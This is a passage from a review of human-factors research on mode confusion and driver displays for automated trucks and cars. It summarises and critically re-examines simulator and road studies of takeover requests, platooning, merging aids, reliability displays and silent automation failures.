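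Plum and Shi add that a display can nudge the driver into suitable behaviour without correcting the driver's belief about the mode. They set out the possibilities as a tree, in which each path from belief to behaviour has its own probability. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 operators are supervising trucks at Level 2, and 20 of them wrongly believe that they are at Level 3. Ten of those 20 watch the road anyway, while 16 of the 80 who know the mode look at their phones.

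| Operator's belief | Watches the road | Looks away | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 (correct) | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Level 3 (wrong) | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Total | 74 | 26 | 100 |

Researchers who took looking away as proof of confusion would count 26 operators as confused. That total is close to the true figure of 20, but 16 of the 26 knew the mode, and the count would miss half of the operators who didn't.

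Now suppose a new display beeps whenever an operator looks away, and this halves the number who look away in both groups. 20 operators would still be wrong about the mode, but the researchers would count 13 confused operators instead of 26 and might conclude that the display had halved mode confusion. The beep may be worth having anyway, since more operators would be watching the road.

Plum and Shi regard mode awareness as a matter of degree, because a driver's knowledge of the system and of the current situation may each be partly right. Drivers' beliefs therefore don't always fit neatly into the table. Plum and Shi recommend combining several measures to rule out other explanations.

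### Testing knowledge and behaviour together

Kurpiers and colleagues proposed a way to measure whether an operator knows the mode in a simulator. Before and after the drive, participants explain the main features of each system, sort statements about its limits and the driver's duties, and answer questions about its icons and buttons.

In between, they practise and then drive manually for a short time to provide a baseline for their gaze. The car then drives at Level 2, at Level 3 until it issues a takeover request, and at Level 2 again. Each automated stretch lasts about eight to ten minutes. Both levels work flawlessly at first, which makes them feel alike and confusion as likely as possible. Near the end of the second Level 2 stretch, the road curves and the car continues straight ahead without alerting the driver.

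Drivers who understand their role should watch the road as much at Level 2 as in manual driving, and as much in the second Level 2 stretch as in the first. They may look away more at Level 3, but Kurpiers and colleagues do not count it as confusion if a driver chooses to keep watching. An interview about the silent failure and a questionnaire about trust help explain any lapse.

Kurpiers and colleagues give an example of the approach from a similar study by Feldhütter and colleagues in a fixed-base car simulator. Participants looked at the centre of the road 89% of the time in manual driving, 51% in the first Level 2 stretch and 18% in the second. When the car failed to follow the curve, 16% intervened before it left the track, and 29% had still not taken over when it was completely off the track.

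Kurpiers and colleagues interpret this as a typical lack of mode awareness. The results show dangerous supervision, but the cause is less clear. Much of the decline came in the first Level 2 stretch, before the participants had driven at Level 3, so they were probably not just carrying over a habit from the higher level. Trust or boredom could also explain it. The further fall to 18% fits the idea that Level 3 had taught them to look away, but they had also been driving for longer. The proposed method always uses the same order of stretches, and Kurpiers and colleagues acknowledge that tiredness could affect the last one and suggest measuring sleepiness. A second group that drove at Level 2 throughout would help to separate the effect of Level 3 from the effect of driving for longer.

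The method has not been validated, largely because there is no accepted measure to compare it with. It also uses short drives to avoid fatigue, but a truck operator may have to keep track of the mode late in an 11-hour shift.

### Looking for confusion in a real car

Van der Ploeg and colleagues at TNO wanted to know whether an authority approving a new vehicle could find likely causes of mode confusion in the finished product. They adapted an engineering standard called *safety of the intended functionality*, which deals with dangers that arise even when nothing has broken.

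The assessor first uses the owner's manual to draw a diagram of the car's modes and the ways it can move between them, then lists the signals that the car and driver exchange during each change. Each signal could fail because the sender doesn't transmit it, or because the receiver doesn't notice it or misunderstands it. The assessor then takes the car on the road to see which of these failures happen.

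The team tried this around Düsseldorf in a BMW 740d, which has features from Level 0 to Level 3. Members of the test team, rather than a sample of ordinary drivers, drove the car and noted what confused them, concentrating on two changes of mode.

The first change was from hands-on to hands-off Level 2 driving. The manual led the team to expect the car to make this change automatically. Instead, the dashboard showed that the hands-off mode was ready, and the car activated it only when the driver let go of the wheel. The manual also said green lights in the steering wheel would show when the assisted modes were active. The team had switched this option on, but the wheel lit up only for takeover requests.

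The second was from Level 3 to manual driving. The Level 3 feature worked only in slow motorway traffic, up to 60 km/h. Once, the traffic ahead sped up within seconds of the feature's activation, and the car signalled the driver to take over. The driver pressed the accelerator to the floor while touching the wheel only lightly, but nothing happened. "I couldn't press the throttle, it would not accelerate?" the driver said. The car followed an international regulation under which the accelerator ends Level 3 driving only if the driver is also holding the wheel. The driver understood that it was time to take over, but not which actions would end Level 3 driving.

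This incident also shows that reaction times can mislead. A researcher who timed only the first pedal press would have recorded a prompt takeover, even though the automation was still in control.

On another run, with roadworks ahead, the head-up display warned that the Level 3 feature was "ending soon" but showed no countdown. The driver took this as an early reminder. The takeover request then came suddenly, and the driver responded in time because they happened to be watching the road.

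These tests show that someone who has read the manual carefully can still misunderstand a car already on the market, and they identify signals to improve. They cannot show how often ordinary drivers would make the same mistakes. Other drivers on the team had no trouble with the change from Level 3 when they did not urgently need to accelerate. Van der Ploeg and colleagues also warn that assessors' experience could bias the results, and say they do not know how to find every situation that might cause confusion.

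### Trust, preference and safety

Experiments on displays often report how much drivers trust the automation, whether they would use it and which display they prefer. These results don't measure mode awareness. Trust is an attitude toward the automation, and an operator can know that a truck is at Level 2 and still trust it too much to keep watching. In *The impact of visual user interfaces on drivers' understanding* (2025), a study of Level 2 vehicles, changing the display did not affect trust. That result alone does not show whether drivers understood the mode any better.

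Participants' preferences can also be misleading. All of Eom and Lee's participants preferred the redesigned cruise control, although there was no sign that it reduced their most dangerous mistake.

An experiment may show that a display reduces mode confusion without showing that it prevents crashes. An operator may know the mode and still brake too late, or be wrong about it on an empty, straight road and come to no harm. In the road studies that van der Ploeg and colleagues reviewed, drivers were repeatedly wrong about the mode, but none of these mistakes led to a hazard.

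## Simulator experiments with truck interfaces

Few experiments have tested displays for automated trucks, nearly all in simulators. Some used professional drivers, while others used people with only a car licence. Most recorded which display people preferred or how they reacted to an event, but few recorded what drivers believed the automation was doing.

### Requests to take over

A Level 3 driver may be reading when they have to start driving again. In *Takeover Requests in Highly Automated Truck Driving*, Richardson, Flohr and Michel (2018) tested how much information the takeover request should contain. They ran 32 people through three motorway drives each in a moving truck simulator at the Technical University of Munich, and discarded the data from two because of simulation errors. The other 30 were truck drivers who averaged 25 years' experience. The drivers read an article on a tablet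 while the automation drove at up to 80 km/h.

A light strip below the cab's windscreen glowed turquoise when the automation was on and red when the driver had to take over. If there was time to prepare, it turned orange before red. The instrument cluster showed the mode and the reason the automation was about to stop, such as a construction site. The cab also had a head-up display, speech and chimes. The three versions differed only in the takeover request, which read "Please take over", "Please take over in 10 s" or "Please take over in 220 m".

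At 80 km/h a truck covers 220 metres in ten seconds, so the two countdowns gave the same information in different units. They would differ in slow traffic, since a truck travelling at 20 km/h would take 40 seconds to cover 220 metres.

Each drive included four takeovers. The truck's map included a construction site and the end of the motorway, so the truck gave 60 seconds' notice of each. It gave only ten seconds' notice when lane markings were missing or a sensor failed. The table shows the drivers' average ratings.

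| Rating | No countdown | Time countdown | Distance countdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness (−2 to +2) | 1.12 | 1.45 | 1.30 |
| Satisfaction (−2 to +2) | 1.13 | 1.48 | 1.41 |
| Interference with the other task (0 to 5, lower is better) | 1.60 | 1.83 | 1.27 |
| Difficulty of controlling the situation (0 to 10, lower is better) | 2.48 | 2.02 | 1.96 |

Drivers liked the plain request but found both countdowns more useful and satisfying. It is less clear which countdown was better. Drivers rated the time countdown significantly more useful, but the distance countdown interfered less with their reading, and they favoured it in interviews. Richardson and colleagues also favour distance, and suggest that truck drivers are used to working with distances on the road.

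The ratings do not show that a countdown makes takeovers safer, and the researchers did not record response times. From videos and notes, they found driving errors in 20 of 360 takeovers, with no sign that the display made a difference. Eleven of the errors happened at the construction site, where four drivers hit the guardrail, but the simulator's vague steering may have contributed. Drivers tended to take over immediately, however much time they had left, so they may have valued the countdown mainly as reassurance.

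In this experiment, the truck requested a takeover every time it met a hazard, so it never failed silently. It also requested a takeover for no visible reason once in each drive. The truck maker MAN paid for the study and employed one of its authors.

Drivers may also fail to respond to a takeover request. HADRIAN, an EU-funded research project, designed an interface for this situation in long-haul trucks at Level 3 and above. *Improved Autonomous Trucker-Vehicle Dialogue under Critical Scenarios through fluid-HMI* (Kabbani, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes a display that adapts to the state of the driver, the truck and the surroundings. If the monitoring system finds the driver distracted when a takeover is due, a message appears and an alarm sounds, becoming more urgent if the driver does not respond. If the driver still does nothing, the truck parks itself in the nearest safe area and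 announces this with a different message and sound.

In studies during the design work, more than 20 professional drivers saw the interface in critical situations and picked out the information they found valuable. Kabbani and colleagues describe the design steps but report no results from these studies, so they give no data to support their conclusion that the interface improves safety and attention. An adaptive display might even be harder to learn, because its appearance would depend on the driver's condition as well as the truck's mode.

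### Views from above when merging and changing lanes

A supervisor may also have to judge whether the automation is about to do something dangerous. De Jonge's (2019) master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Evaluating two automation feedback aids’ influence on the acceptance of automated truck merging systems*, tested two displays that might help with this when a truck joins a motorway. The 41 participants had car licences and were 27 years old on average. De Jonge had wanted experienced truck drivers but could not recruit any without paying them.

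Participants sat in a fixed-base truck simulator and watched recordings of a 40-tonne truck merging into a line of vehicles at 80 km/h. The steering wheel and pedals did nothing, but participants could press a key to abort the run if the merge looked unsafe. Each person watched four merges with only an icon showing that the automation was on, four with an added confidence bar, and four with an added overhead view of the truck and nearby traffic. De Jonge excluded five people who reported feeling no vulnerability during the experiment, which left 36 people and 432 runs.

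| Display | Aborts with a 33 m gap (72 runs) | Aborts with a 47 m gap (72 runs) | All aborts (144 runs) | Trust (1 to 7) | Usefulness (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On/off icon only | 20 | 2 | 22 | 4.34 | 3.39 |
| Icon and confidence bar | 11 | 2 | 13 | 4.44 | 3.59 |
| Icon and top view | 5 | 1 | 6 | 4.55 | 3.78 |

There were fewer aborts with either display. The small differences in trust could easily be due to chance, and skin conductance, which de Jonge used to measure mental workload, did not differ.

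The evidence for the confidence bar is weaker than the thesis's *p*-value suggests. The thesis gives a one-sided *p* of 0.019 for the drop from 22 aborts to 13, but the test treated 22 out of 144 as the exact rate without an aid. A rough check that allows for chance in both counts gives about 0.05. The evidence for the top view, with which aborts fell to 6, is stronger. Both the test and the rough check treat every run as independent, although two participants made 15 of the 41 aborts and 19 made none.

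Even if the drop is real, it does not show that people got better at stopping dangerous merges and allowing safe ones. Suppose 10 of every 100 merges would end in a collision, and people without an aid abort 8 of those 10 along with 14 safe ones. A display that cut the needless aborts from 14 to 4 and left the 8 correct ones unchanged would have improved their judgement. If the correct aborts also fell, from 8 to 3, people would only have become more accepting of the automation, and five more merges would end in a collision.

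De Jonge's experiment could not distinguish these outcomes because all the recorded merges ended without a collision. Someone who never looked at the screen would have had a perfect record. The confidence bar could hardly have improved anyone's judgement anyway, because it stayed at 95% in all the test merges, whether the gap was 33 metres or 47. It could only reassure people, and some participants distrusted it because it never moved. (Experiments with cars have tested reliability displays that do change.)

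The top view did show the size of the gap. But de Jonge calculates in the same thesis that a truck of this length needs a gap of about 76 metres to change lanes safely, much more than either gap in the experiment. Once the truck had moved into the smaller gap, the space in front of and behind it totalled only about 15 metres. By the 76-metre standard, the people who aborted were right to do so. Drivers often merge into gaps this tight in heavy traffic, but the result is better evidence that the top view made people accept a tight merge than that it helped them judge whether the merge was safe.

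The top view may have had this effect partly because it was true to scale. De Jonge notes that drivers looking through the windscreen underestimate distances along the road, so the same vehicles seem farther away on the display. As a result, some participants thought a car was missing from it.

In a Japanese experiment, a view from above was also associated with smaller gaps. Sugimachi and Suda (2024), in *Design of Human–Machine Interface for Truck Platooning Using Driving Simulator*, tested eight men with heavy-vehicle licences, three of whom worked in transport. In a moving simulator, all eight manually drove the first truck of a three-truck platoon, with nobody in the trucks behind. They were therefore responsible for changing lanes safely with a 44-metre platoon, most of which they could not see directly.

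All the drivers had camera images in place of mirrors, including an image from the last truck. In half the conditions they also had an overhead view of 120 metres of road, which marked dangerously close vehicles in red. With the overhead view, they took 6.5 seconds to change lanes, compared with 6.8 without it, and their heart rate rose by 1.1 beats per minute, compared with 2.3. They also rated safety checks as easier with it, at 3.6 out of 5 compared with 3.1.

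They also left less room, with the average distance to the next vehicle behind the platoon after a lane change falling from 96 metres to 77. At 80 km/h, the speed of traffic in that lane, 77 metres is still about three and a half seconds, so the average lane change was not reckless. But some drivers warned that the display might tempt them to stare at it or to change lanes with less room. Sugimachi and Suda take the warning seriously and conclude that such a convenient display could make drivers less alert. With only eight drivers and no significance tests, the differences may be partly due to chance.

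### Displays for drivers in a platoon

The driver of a following truck in a platoon has a different problem, which is to know whether the trucks are still linked.

*In-Vehicle Human–Machine Interface to Support Drivers in Conditionally Automated Platooning* (Hager, Sabry and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research on what drivers want to see. In a questionnaire study, truck drivers preferred information about their own truck and nearby traffic to information about the whole platoon. Zheng and colleagues (2013) found the same preference in a simulator study, whose participants also preferred displays that combined numbers and graphics. Physiological measurements showed that their stress rose as the gap to the vehicle ahead shrank. In another simulator study, drivers became less comfortable at gaps below about 16 metres and felt more at risk below about 7 metres.

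Friedrichs, Ostendorp and Lüdtke (2016) compared two visual displays for truck platooning in a simulator. According to Hager and colleagues, the displays improved trust, helped drivers anticipate hazards and reduced crashes. However, the simulator did not move and the displays made no sound, so a collision may have felt less urgent than on the road.

The right display may also depend on how much of the driving the truck does. Hjälmdahl, Krupenia and Thorslund (2017) compared partial and full automation in a simulated truck platoon. Partial automation increased the work of supervising, while full automation left drivers sleepier and less alert. A busy supervisor might need a simpler display, and a sleepy one might need a display that attracts attention.

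Hager and colleagues then tested their own display on 50 licensed drivers with an average age of 33. They do not describe the participants as professional drivers or specify that the simulated vehicle was a truck. The display showed the word "connected" or "disconnected", a link symbol that was green while the vehicles were linked, and the distance to the vehicle ahead in metres. An alarm sounded if the distance fell below a set limit.

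After about five minutes' practice in a moving simulator, each participant completed three runs with the display and three without it. Their vehicle automatically followed another at 80 km/h with a gap of 10 metres, less than half a second of travel. At a random point, the lead vehicle braked mildly, moderately or hard and the link between the vehicles broke, so the participant had to avoid a collision. Participants could also intervene earlier with the wheel or pedals if they felt too close. The researchers call this Level 3 automation, but they made participants responsible for supervising it, which is a Level 2 duty.

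| Lead vehicle's braking | Early interventions per run, with display | Early interventions per run, without | Runs with a collision, with display | Runs with a collision, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild (2 m/s²) | 1.18 | 1.90 | 19 of 49 (39%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Moderate (4 m/s²) | 1.13 | 1.73 | 21 of 47 (45%) | 13 of 48 (27%) |
| Hard (6 m/s²) | 1.06 | 1.74 | 16 of 49 (33%) | 9 of 50 (18%) |
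| All runs | 1.12 | 1.79 | 56 of 145 (39%) | 32 of 148 (22%) |

After adjusting for trial order and differences between people, Hager and colleagues estimated that participants intervened 1.8 times as often without the display (95% interval 1.33 to 2.45). This is clear evidence that the display changed their behaviour before the lead vehicle braked.

The collision results are harder to interpret because there were many more collisions with the display, yet the researchers report no significant difference (*p* = 0.11). In the raw counts, the odds of a collision were about 2.3 times as high with the display. If each run were independent and trial order did not matter, a difference that large would arise by chance in only about one in 600 experiments. The researchers' statistical model, which allowed each person a different underlying tendency to collide and adjusted for trial order, gave a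 lower estimate of about 1.65 times the odds. The difference is not significant because the 95% interval for this estimate, 0.89 to 3.06, includes 1, which would mean no effect.

Trial order probably explains much of the reduction. It had a strong effect on collisions (*p* = 0.002), as one would expect if people improved with practice. Suppose 40% of people collide in each of their first three runs and 20% in each of their last three, regardless of the display. If everyone used the display first, there would be twice as many collisions with it as without it, entirely because of practice.

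Hager and colleagues randomised the order of the three braking strengths, but they do not report balancing which display condition came first. They acknowledge that trial order was linked to the display condition. This makes it harder to separate the effect of the display from the effect of practice, so the model's estimate is less certain. If equal numbers of people had started with and without the display, adjusting for order should have made little difference.

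The display may still have increased collisions. The interval runs from slightly lower odds of a collision to about three times the odds, and most of it is on the harmful side. The result isn't significant, which here seems to mean that the experiment couldn't settle whether the display affects collisions.

The fall in early interventions might help explain such an increase. When the link is working, braking because the gap feels too short is unnecessary and disrupts the platoon, since any vehicles behind have to brake as well. Hager and colleagues therefore count fewer interventions as an improvement. A driver who can see that the vehicles are connected and the gap is steady has good reason not to intervene.

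But intervening early may also have prepared the driver for the link breaking, because pressing the brake would widen the gap and leave the driver's foot near the pedal. If the lead vehicle braked hard and the follower kept its speed, a 10-metre gap would close in about 1.8 seconds and a 20-metre gap in 2.6. Participants who trusted the green symbol may therefore have been closer and less ready when the link broke. Hager and colleagues recorded the gap throughout, so comparing it at the moment of braking would test this explanation.

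The display may also have drawn drivers' eyes away from the road. It sat to the driver's right, and its symbol changed just when the driver needed to watch the vehicle ahead. The alarm sounded when the distance to that vehicle became short, not when the link broke, so it may have come too late to help. The researchers suggest making the display more noticeable in critical situations.

Their results on reaction times are inconclusive. People took about 14% longer to brake without the display, but the interval ranges from 17% less time to 56% more. The researchers also say they limited this analysis to runs in which the follower was at least two seconds behind when braking began. At 80 km/h that is 44 metres, so the limit as described would exclude anyone still at the intended gap of 10 metres.

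The lead vehicle braked in every run, so participants must soon have learned to expect it. A driver in a real platoon might go for hours without an emergency. The display could then be more useful as a reminder that the trucks are linked, but the driver might also be less ready to respond when the link breaks.

### When a planned overtaking manoeuvre fails

Trucks can also cooperate without forming a platoon. On German motorways, one truck often overtakes another while driving only a couple of kilometres per hour faster, blocking a lane for a long time. A cooperative system can arrange by radio for the slower truck to reduce its speed. Fank, Knies and Diermeyer (2021), in *Analysis of a Human-Machine Interface for Cooperative Truck Overtaking Maneuvers on Freeways*, tested what drivers do when such an arrangement fails.

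Thirty current or former truck drivers, with an average of 28 years' experience, took part in an experiment in a moving-base truck simulator in Munich. The drivers made the decisions and changed lanes themselves, so the system was at Level 0 or 1. A display in the instrument cluster showed each step of the manoeuvre, and sounds marked important changes.

The researchers first compared a version in which the driver sent the request to cooperate with one that sent it automatically. Drivers gave the automatic version a higher usability score, 89 out of 100 compared with 84, and most preferred it, but they did not complete significantly more manoeuvres with it. Drivers evidently found the display easy to use but did not always follow its instructions. They changed lanes too early or too late in about a quarter of the manoeuvres across both versions.

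The researchers then staged three failures. Each driver experienced all three both with warning icons alone and with icons plus a short text explanation. In the first failure, the system shut down when the trucks were almost level, and drivers carried on overtaking about 90% of the time. In the second, the other truck sped up again soon after the driver pulled out. About half the drivers braked and moved back behind it, while others stayed in the left lane or sped up. In the third, the surrounding traffic left no gap, and drivers stayed in their lane about 92% of the time.

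The text made no difference to these reactions, which seem to have depended more on how far through overtaking the drivers were. A driver who is nearly past another truck has little reason to brake and drop back just because the system has shut down.

After each failure, the researchers asked the driver why the manoeuvre had been called off. Drivers gave the right reason in 91% of the 90 cases with text and 86% of the 90 with icons alone. The difference was not statistically significant, and Fank and colleagues conclude that icons are enough. That is reasonable for this system, but the experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit from text.

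This comes closer than a preference rating to measuring whether drivers understood the system's state. However, the display announced every failure, and each type always occurred at the same point in the manoeuvre. By the second version, drivers had already seen all three failures. The experiment therefore shows how well they understood a warning, but not whether they would notice a failure that the display did not announce. The drivers rated the failures as harmless or unpleasant rather than dangerous, and Fank and colleagues acknowledge that drivers might react differently on a real road.

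### The American study of commercial drivers

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking in the United States, has commissioned a larger simulator study from the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute. FMCSA's *Human Factors Considerations in Commercial Motor Vehicle Automated Driving Systems* describes a plan to test about 100 working drivers with commercial licences. Half will supervise a simulated truck at Level 2, and half will drive one at Level 3. Each session will last about four hours, and the drivers will return for a second session on training.

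Hallquist (2024) describes the tasks in *Human Factors in ADAS and ADS-Equipped CMVs*. On one drive, the Level 2 group will text, read or reach for objects at set points, including places with hidden hazards. On another, they will search a stack of freight documents whenever they feel it is safe, which resembles the method Forster and colleagues used to study mode awareness. The Level 3 group will watch a training video or do a puzzle until the truck issues a takeover request. On a second drive, they may use their phones or read.

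The researchers will track the drivers' eyes and record their steering and braking. Between drives, they will ask about the traffic and signs in the scene to check whether the drivers were paying attention. They also want to learn which alerts best prepare a Level 3 driver to take over, and the minimum warning the driver needs. The study could therefore supply the evidence on takeover performance that Richardson and colleagues did not collect. The researchers do not plan to compare displays that show the active mode.

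The 20-minute computer training covers what the automation can do, what it requires of the driver and the risks of distraction. Some drivers will receive it before their second simulator session and others halfway through. This could show whether training corrects misunderstandings that a better display would not. FMCSA cites early research in which some commercial drivers did not understand the automated features in their vehicles, and either relied on them too much or did not use them at all.

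The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2022), which investigates crashes, supported the plan but urged FMCSA to also test how well the systems keep drivers engaged, for example by tracking their heads or eyes. It argued that training should complement such technology. Another commenter wanted longer sessions to study fatigue. FMCSA replied that the study was about distraction, although the eye trackers might reveal some fatigue.

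The study has progressed slowly since FMCSA announced it in September 2022. In 2023 the agency was still preparing its request for government approval to collect data, according to its *Human Factors in ADS-equipped Commercial Motor Vehicles* (2023). Hallquist reported that by April 2024 the team was recruiting drivers and preparing to collect data. The plan allowed 18 months for data collection, and the budget ran to the 2025 fiscal year. FMCSA does not appear to have published results by early December 2026, and it is unclear whether the sessions are complete.

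FMCSA has also commissioned a study from Virginia Tech that will examine fatigue directly. FMCSA (2025) describes interviews and simulator tests of four ways for a person to work with an automated truck, either from the cab or remotely. The researchers will measure workload, fatigue, alertness and distraction. FMCSA plans to use the results when companies ask for exemptions from the limits on drivers' working hours.

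## Experiments on displays of the automation's limits and reliability

The confidence bar in de Jonge's truck-merging experiment stayed at 95%. Other experiments have tested displays that change with the situation, though mostly with ordinary motorists in car simulators. Some of these displays show how close the car is to a fixed limit of its automation, such as the hardest braking its cruise control can apply. Others, called reliability displays, show how well the automation is currently working.

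In either case, the display is meant to get drivers to step in before the automation fails. But drivers may watch the display when they should be watching the road, and a display can't warn of a failure that the automation doesn't detect.

### Drawing the limits of cruise control as one shape

Adaptive cruise control brakes only moderately. If the vehicle ahead brakes harder, the gap closes, and the driver has to notice and brake too. The closing gap is hard to see at first, so Seppelt and Lee designed a display that makes it more obvious (*Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, 2006).

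Seppelt and Lee used ecological interface design, a method for complex systems such as process plants. The designer works out which physical quantities constrain the task and shows them in a single graphic, so that the operator can see how they relate without combining several numbers mentally. For a car following another, they chose three quantities and used each to control one feature of a yellow shape on a small dashboard screen.

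| Quantity | Calculation | Effect on the shape |
|---|---|---|
| Time headway | Gap ÷ own speed | Sits lower as the headway shrinks |
| Inverse time to collision | Closing speed ÷ gap | Grows taller as a collision gets nearer |
| Closing speed | Own speed − speed of vehicle ahead | Grows wider as the car closes in faster |

Suppose a car travelling at 25 metres per second is 50 metres behind one travelling at 20. Its headway is 2 seconds, and its time to collision, if neither car changes speed, is 10 seconds. When the gap shrinks to 25 metres, the headway is 1 second and the time to collision is 5. The shape is as wide as before because the closing speed is the same, but it is taller and sits lower on the screen.

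The shape is a triangle, like a yield sign, when the car is closing in on the vehicle ahead or matching its speed. It becomes a trapezoid when that vehicle pulls away. Dashed lines mark the limits of cruise control, which in this car can brake at up to 0.28 g, about a third of the car's full braking power. If the triangle spreads past the lines, the car needs to brake harder than cruise control can.

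Seppelt and Lee tested the display on 24 drivers aged 25 to 40 in a fixed-base car simulator. Half had the display and half had nothing in its place. In heavy traffic, the vehicle ahead sometimes braked at about 0.9 g, more than three times the maximum braking of the cruise control. Drivers without the display took longer to brake as these failures became more severe. Drivers with it braked more often and at a consistent headway of about 1.5 seconds.

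The group with the display had no collisions, and the group without it had five. Seppelt and Lee give a *p*-value of 0.025 for this difference, but their test is unreliable for such small counts. If each collision were equally likely in either group, all five would fall in the same group about 6% of the time. The evidence would be weaker if one driver had several of the collisions.

The display may have helped partly by making it easier for drivers to judge their headway. Seppelt and Lee had told everyone to stay 1.5 seconds behind the vehicle ahead and paid a bonus for accuracy, and one of the display's dashed lines marked roughly that headway. Drivers with the display also braked at more consistent headways when driving manually, when the automation's limits didn't matter.

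The display made no significant difference in heavy rain, when the radar lost the vehicle ahead for up to five seconds at a time and the car sped up. Drivers tended to switch cruise control off in these conditions, so they experienced few failures. The display's shape froze whenever the radar lost the vehicle, but it also faded from yellow to grey as the rain grew heavier, and Seppelt and Lee concluded that the fading made the freezing hard to notice.

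As a second task, the researchers had drivers listen to descriptions of restaurants and answer questions about them. In the rain, drivers with the display answered in 2.9 seconds on average, compared with 4.1 seconds without it (*p* = 0.03), and were no less accurate. The display therefore doesn't seem to have added to their mental effort. But the researchers did not record where drivers looked, so it is unclear whether they were looking at the screen when they should have been watching the road.

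The drives also had many more failures than real ones, up to 44 in 20 minutes. Seppelt and Lee suggest that the display might help more when failures are rare, because drivers would rely more on the automation. But it might instead help less, because a truck driver who had gone weeks without seeing the triangle cross its lines could well have stopped looking at it.

### Continuous feedback and warnings

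Drivers can learn from a continuous display in ordinary traffic, while a warning appears only when the automation reaches a limit. Seppelt (2009), in *Supporting operator reliance on automation through continuous feedback*, argued that this is valuable because the automation's ability depends on several things that change together. A driver who has often watched the triangle on the display grow may learn to recognise the traffic that makes it grow.

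Seppelt and Lee (2019), in *Keeping the driver in the loop*, tested displays for adaptive cruise control with 48 drivers in a fixed-base car simulator. The first experiment compared continuous information with discrete warnings. Drivers given continuous information relied on cruise control more appropriately, understood it better, and more often responded to failures proactively. The second experiment compared visual, auditory and combined displays, and the combined display worked best.

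In *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023) played the sound continuously, so a driver who was looking elsewhere could still hear it. This partly answers the objection about distraction.

### Showing that the automation is uncertain

Cruise control has a known braking limit, but a camera's reliability at any moment is harder to determine. Gaspar, Shull and colleagues (2019) report in *Using Human-Machine Interfaces to Convey Feedback in Automated Vehicles* that Beller and colleagues (2013) conveyed uncertainty using a face with an unsure expression and hand gestures. Drivers who saw the face were more likely to recognise that the automation could fail.

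Helldin and colleagues (2013) calculated the automation's uncertainty from visibility in falling snow and displayed it in real time. Drivers with this display performed better when they had to take over, as Yang, Inoue and colleagues (2021) report in *Influences on Drivers' Understandings of Systems by Presenting Image Recognition Results*. A measure like this can reveal poor conditions even when the automation has detected no fault, but it would give no warning of a camera following a line of old road paint on a clear day.

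Gaspar and colleagues compared three displays in a car simulator at the University of Iowa. Sixty drivers aged 25 to 40 each spent about 40 minutes on a highway, mostly under automation, while doing a quiz on a tablet to their right. The researchers offered a $15 bonus for good quiz scores. The automation lost the lane markings six times, and each time it drifted onto the shoulder and issued a takeover request.

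In all three versions, the dashboard showed a green road symbol when the automation was on, and a red steering wheel accompanied by a sound when it requested a takeover. One group had only these signals. A second group also had a confidence bar, which was normally full and green but shortened and turned yellow five seconds before the request. The third group had the same bar and heard a chime when it turned yellow.

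After the request, drivers who had the bar with the chime (*p* = 0.0004) or the bar alone (*p* = 0.018) looked up from the quiz sooner than drivers who had only the symbols. The group with the chime also took control sooner than either of the other groups. Gaspar and colleagues report no significant improvement in takeover time for the bar alone over the symbols.

They call the bar a continuous display, but it had only three levels, so it worked more like an early warning. They also measured response times from the takeover request, by which time drivers with the bar had already had five seconds' notice. The experiment therefore shows that an earlier signal helps, especially one that drivers can hear, but not that drivers benefit from following the automation's confidence from moment to moment.

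Drivers without the bar reported trusting the automation more and feeling more comfortable with it. The automation failed eight times in 40 minutes and deserved limited trust, so this result doesn't count against the bar. However, drivers with the bar also saw it turn yellow four times and recover without any failure, which may have made them more wary. On a long truck route, an operator who saw frequent false alarms like these might learn to ignore the yellow bar.

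### When the automation does not detect its own failure

The other two failures in Gaspar's experiment were silent. The car drifted onto the shoulder as before, but the system issued no takeover request and the confidence bar stayed full and green. Only one of the 60 drivers recovered in time from both. In 63 of the 120 silent failures, the driver looked up only after the simulator had jerked the car back into its lane.

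This was a harsh test because the drivers had a financial reason to concentrate on the quiz. Even so, it shows the weakness of any display that relies on the automation to assess itself. When the automation is wrong about itself, a green bar could be worse than no bar because it gives the operator a reason not to check.

A display can instead show the operator what the automation has detected and let the operator judge whether it has missed anything. Yang and colleagues tried this with 18 drivers aged 20 to 25, who supervised a simulated Level 2 car at 60 km/h. For one group, a head-up display drew a box around each object that the car's image-recognition software identified. The researchers had trained the software to recognise cars, buses and trucks, but not motorcycles or traffic cones. An observant driver could notice that cones never got a box and infer that the car would not brake for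 them.

The boxes did improve drivers' understanding. After two drives, the groups differed significantly on 6 of 12 statements about what the system could recognise or handle safely, including those about motorcycles and bicycles. Chance alone would produce fewer than one such difference on average. But drivers with the boxes were no less likely to think it acceptable to look away or use a phone.

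They also did not step in significantly sooner when a car pulled out in front of them (*p* = 0.56) or cones appeared in their lane (*p* = 0.64). Yang and colleagues concluded from participants' comments that some had been looking at the head-up display when the hazard appeared, so a display near the line of sight can evidently still distract. The experiment had so few drivers that it could easily have missed a modest improvement or delay.

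Missing boxes may also be hard to notice, as the vanished symbols were for Sarter and Woods's pilots. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested both boxes and a green line showing the car's planned path. If the car fails to detect a pedestrian, the line may run straight through that person, and the driver can see the conflict without having to notice a missing box.

Forty-eight drivers used a moving car simulator with an augmented-reality display that could draw boxes and the planned path over the view of the road. A quarter of the drivers saw only the boxes, a quarter only the planned path, a quarter both and a quarter neither. Each driver encountered six silent failures on city streets. In one, for example, the automation did not react to a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle. Half the drivers in each group drove in simulated daylight and half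 at night.

Drivers with the boxes rated their awareness of the situation 0.61 points higher than drivers with no graphics (95% interval 0.17 to 1.04; scores ranged from 2.3 to 7). They also rated it higher than drivers with both the boxes and the path, possibly because the combination was too cluttered.

The planned path mainly increased trust, by about 16 points on its own and 21 with the boxes, on a scale where scores ranged from 0 to 91. This is worrying because the drivers gave these ratings just after the automation had failed.

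Wang and colleagues conclude that the graphics helped drivers take over by making them more aware. Drivers took over successfully in 186 of the 218 events counted, and those who rated their awareness higher succeeded more often. However, they gave these ratings after each event, when they knew how it had ended. A driver who has just hit a pedestrian may rate their awareness as low because of the collision. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence such ratings.

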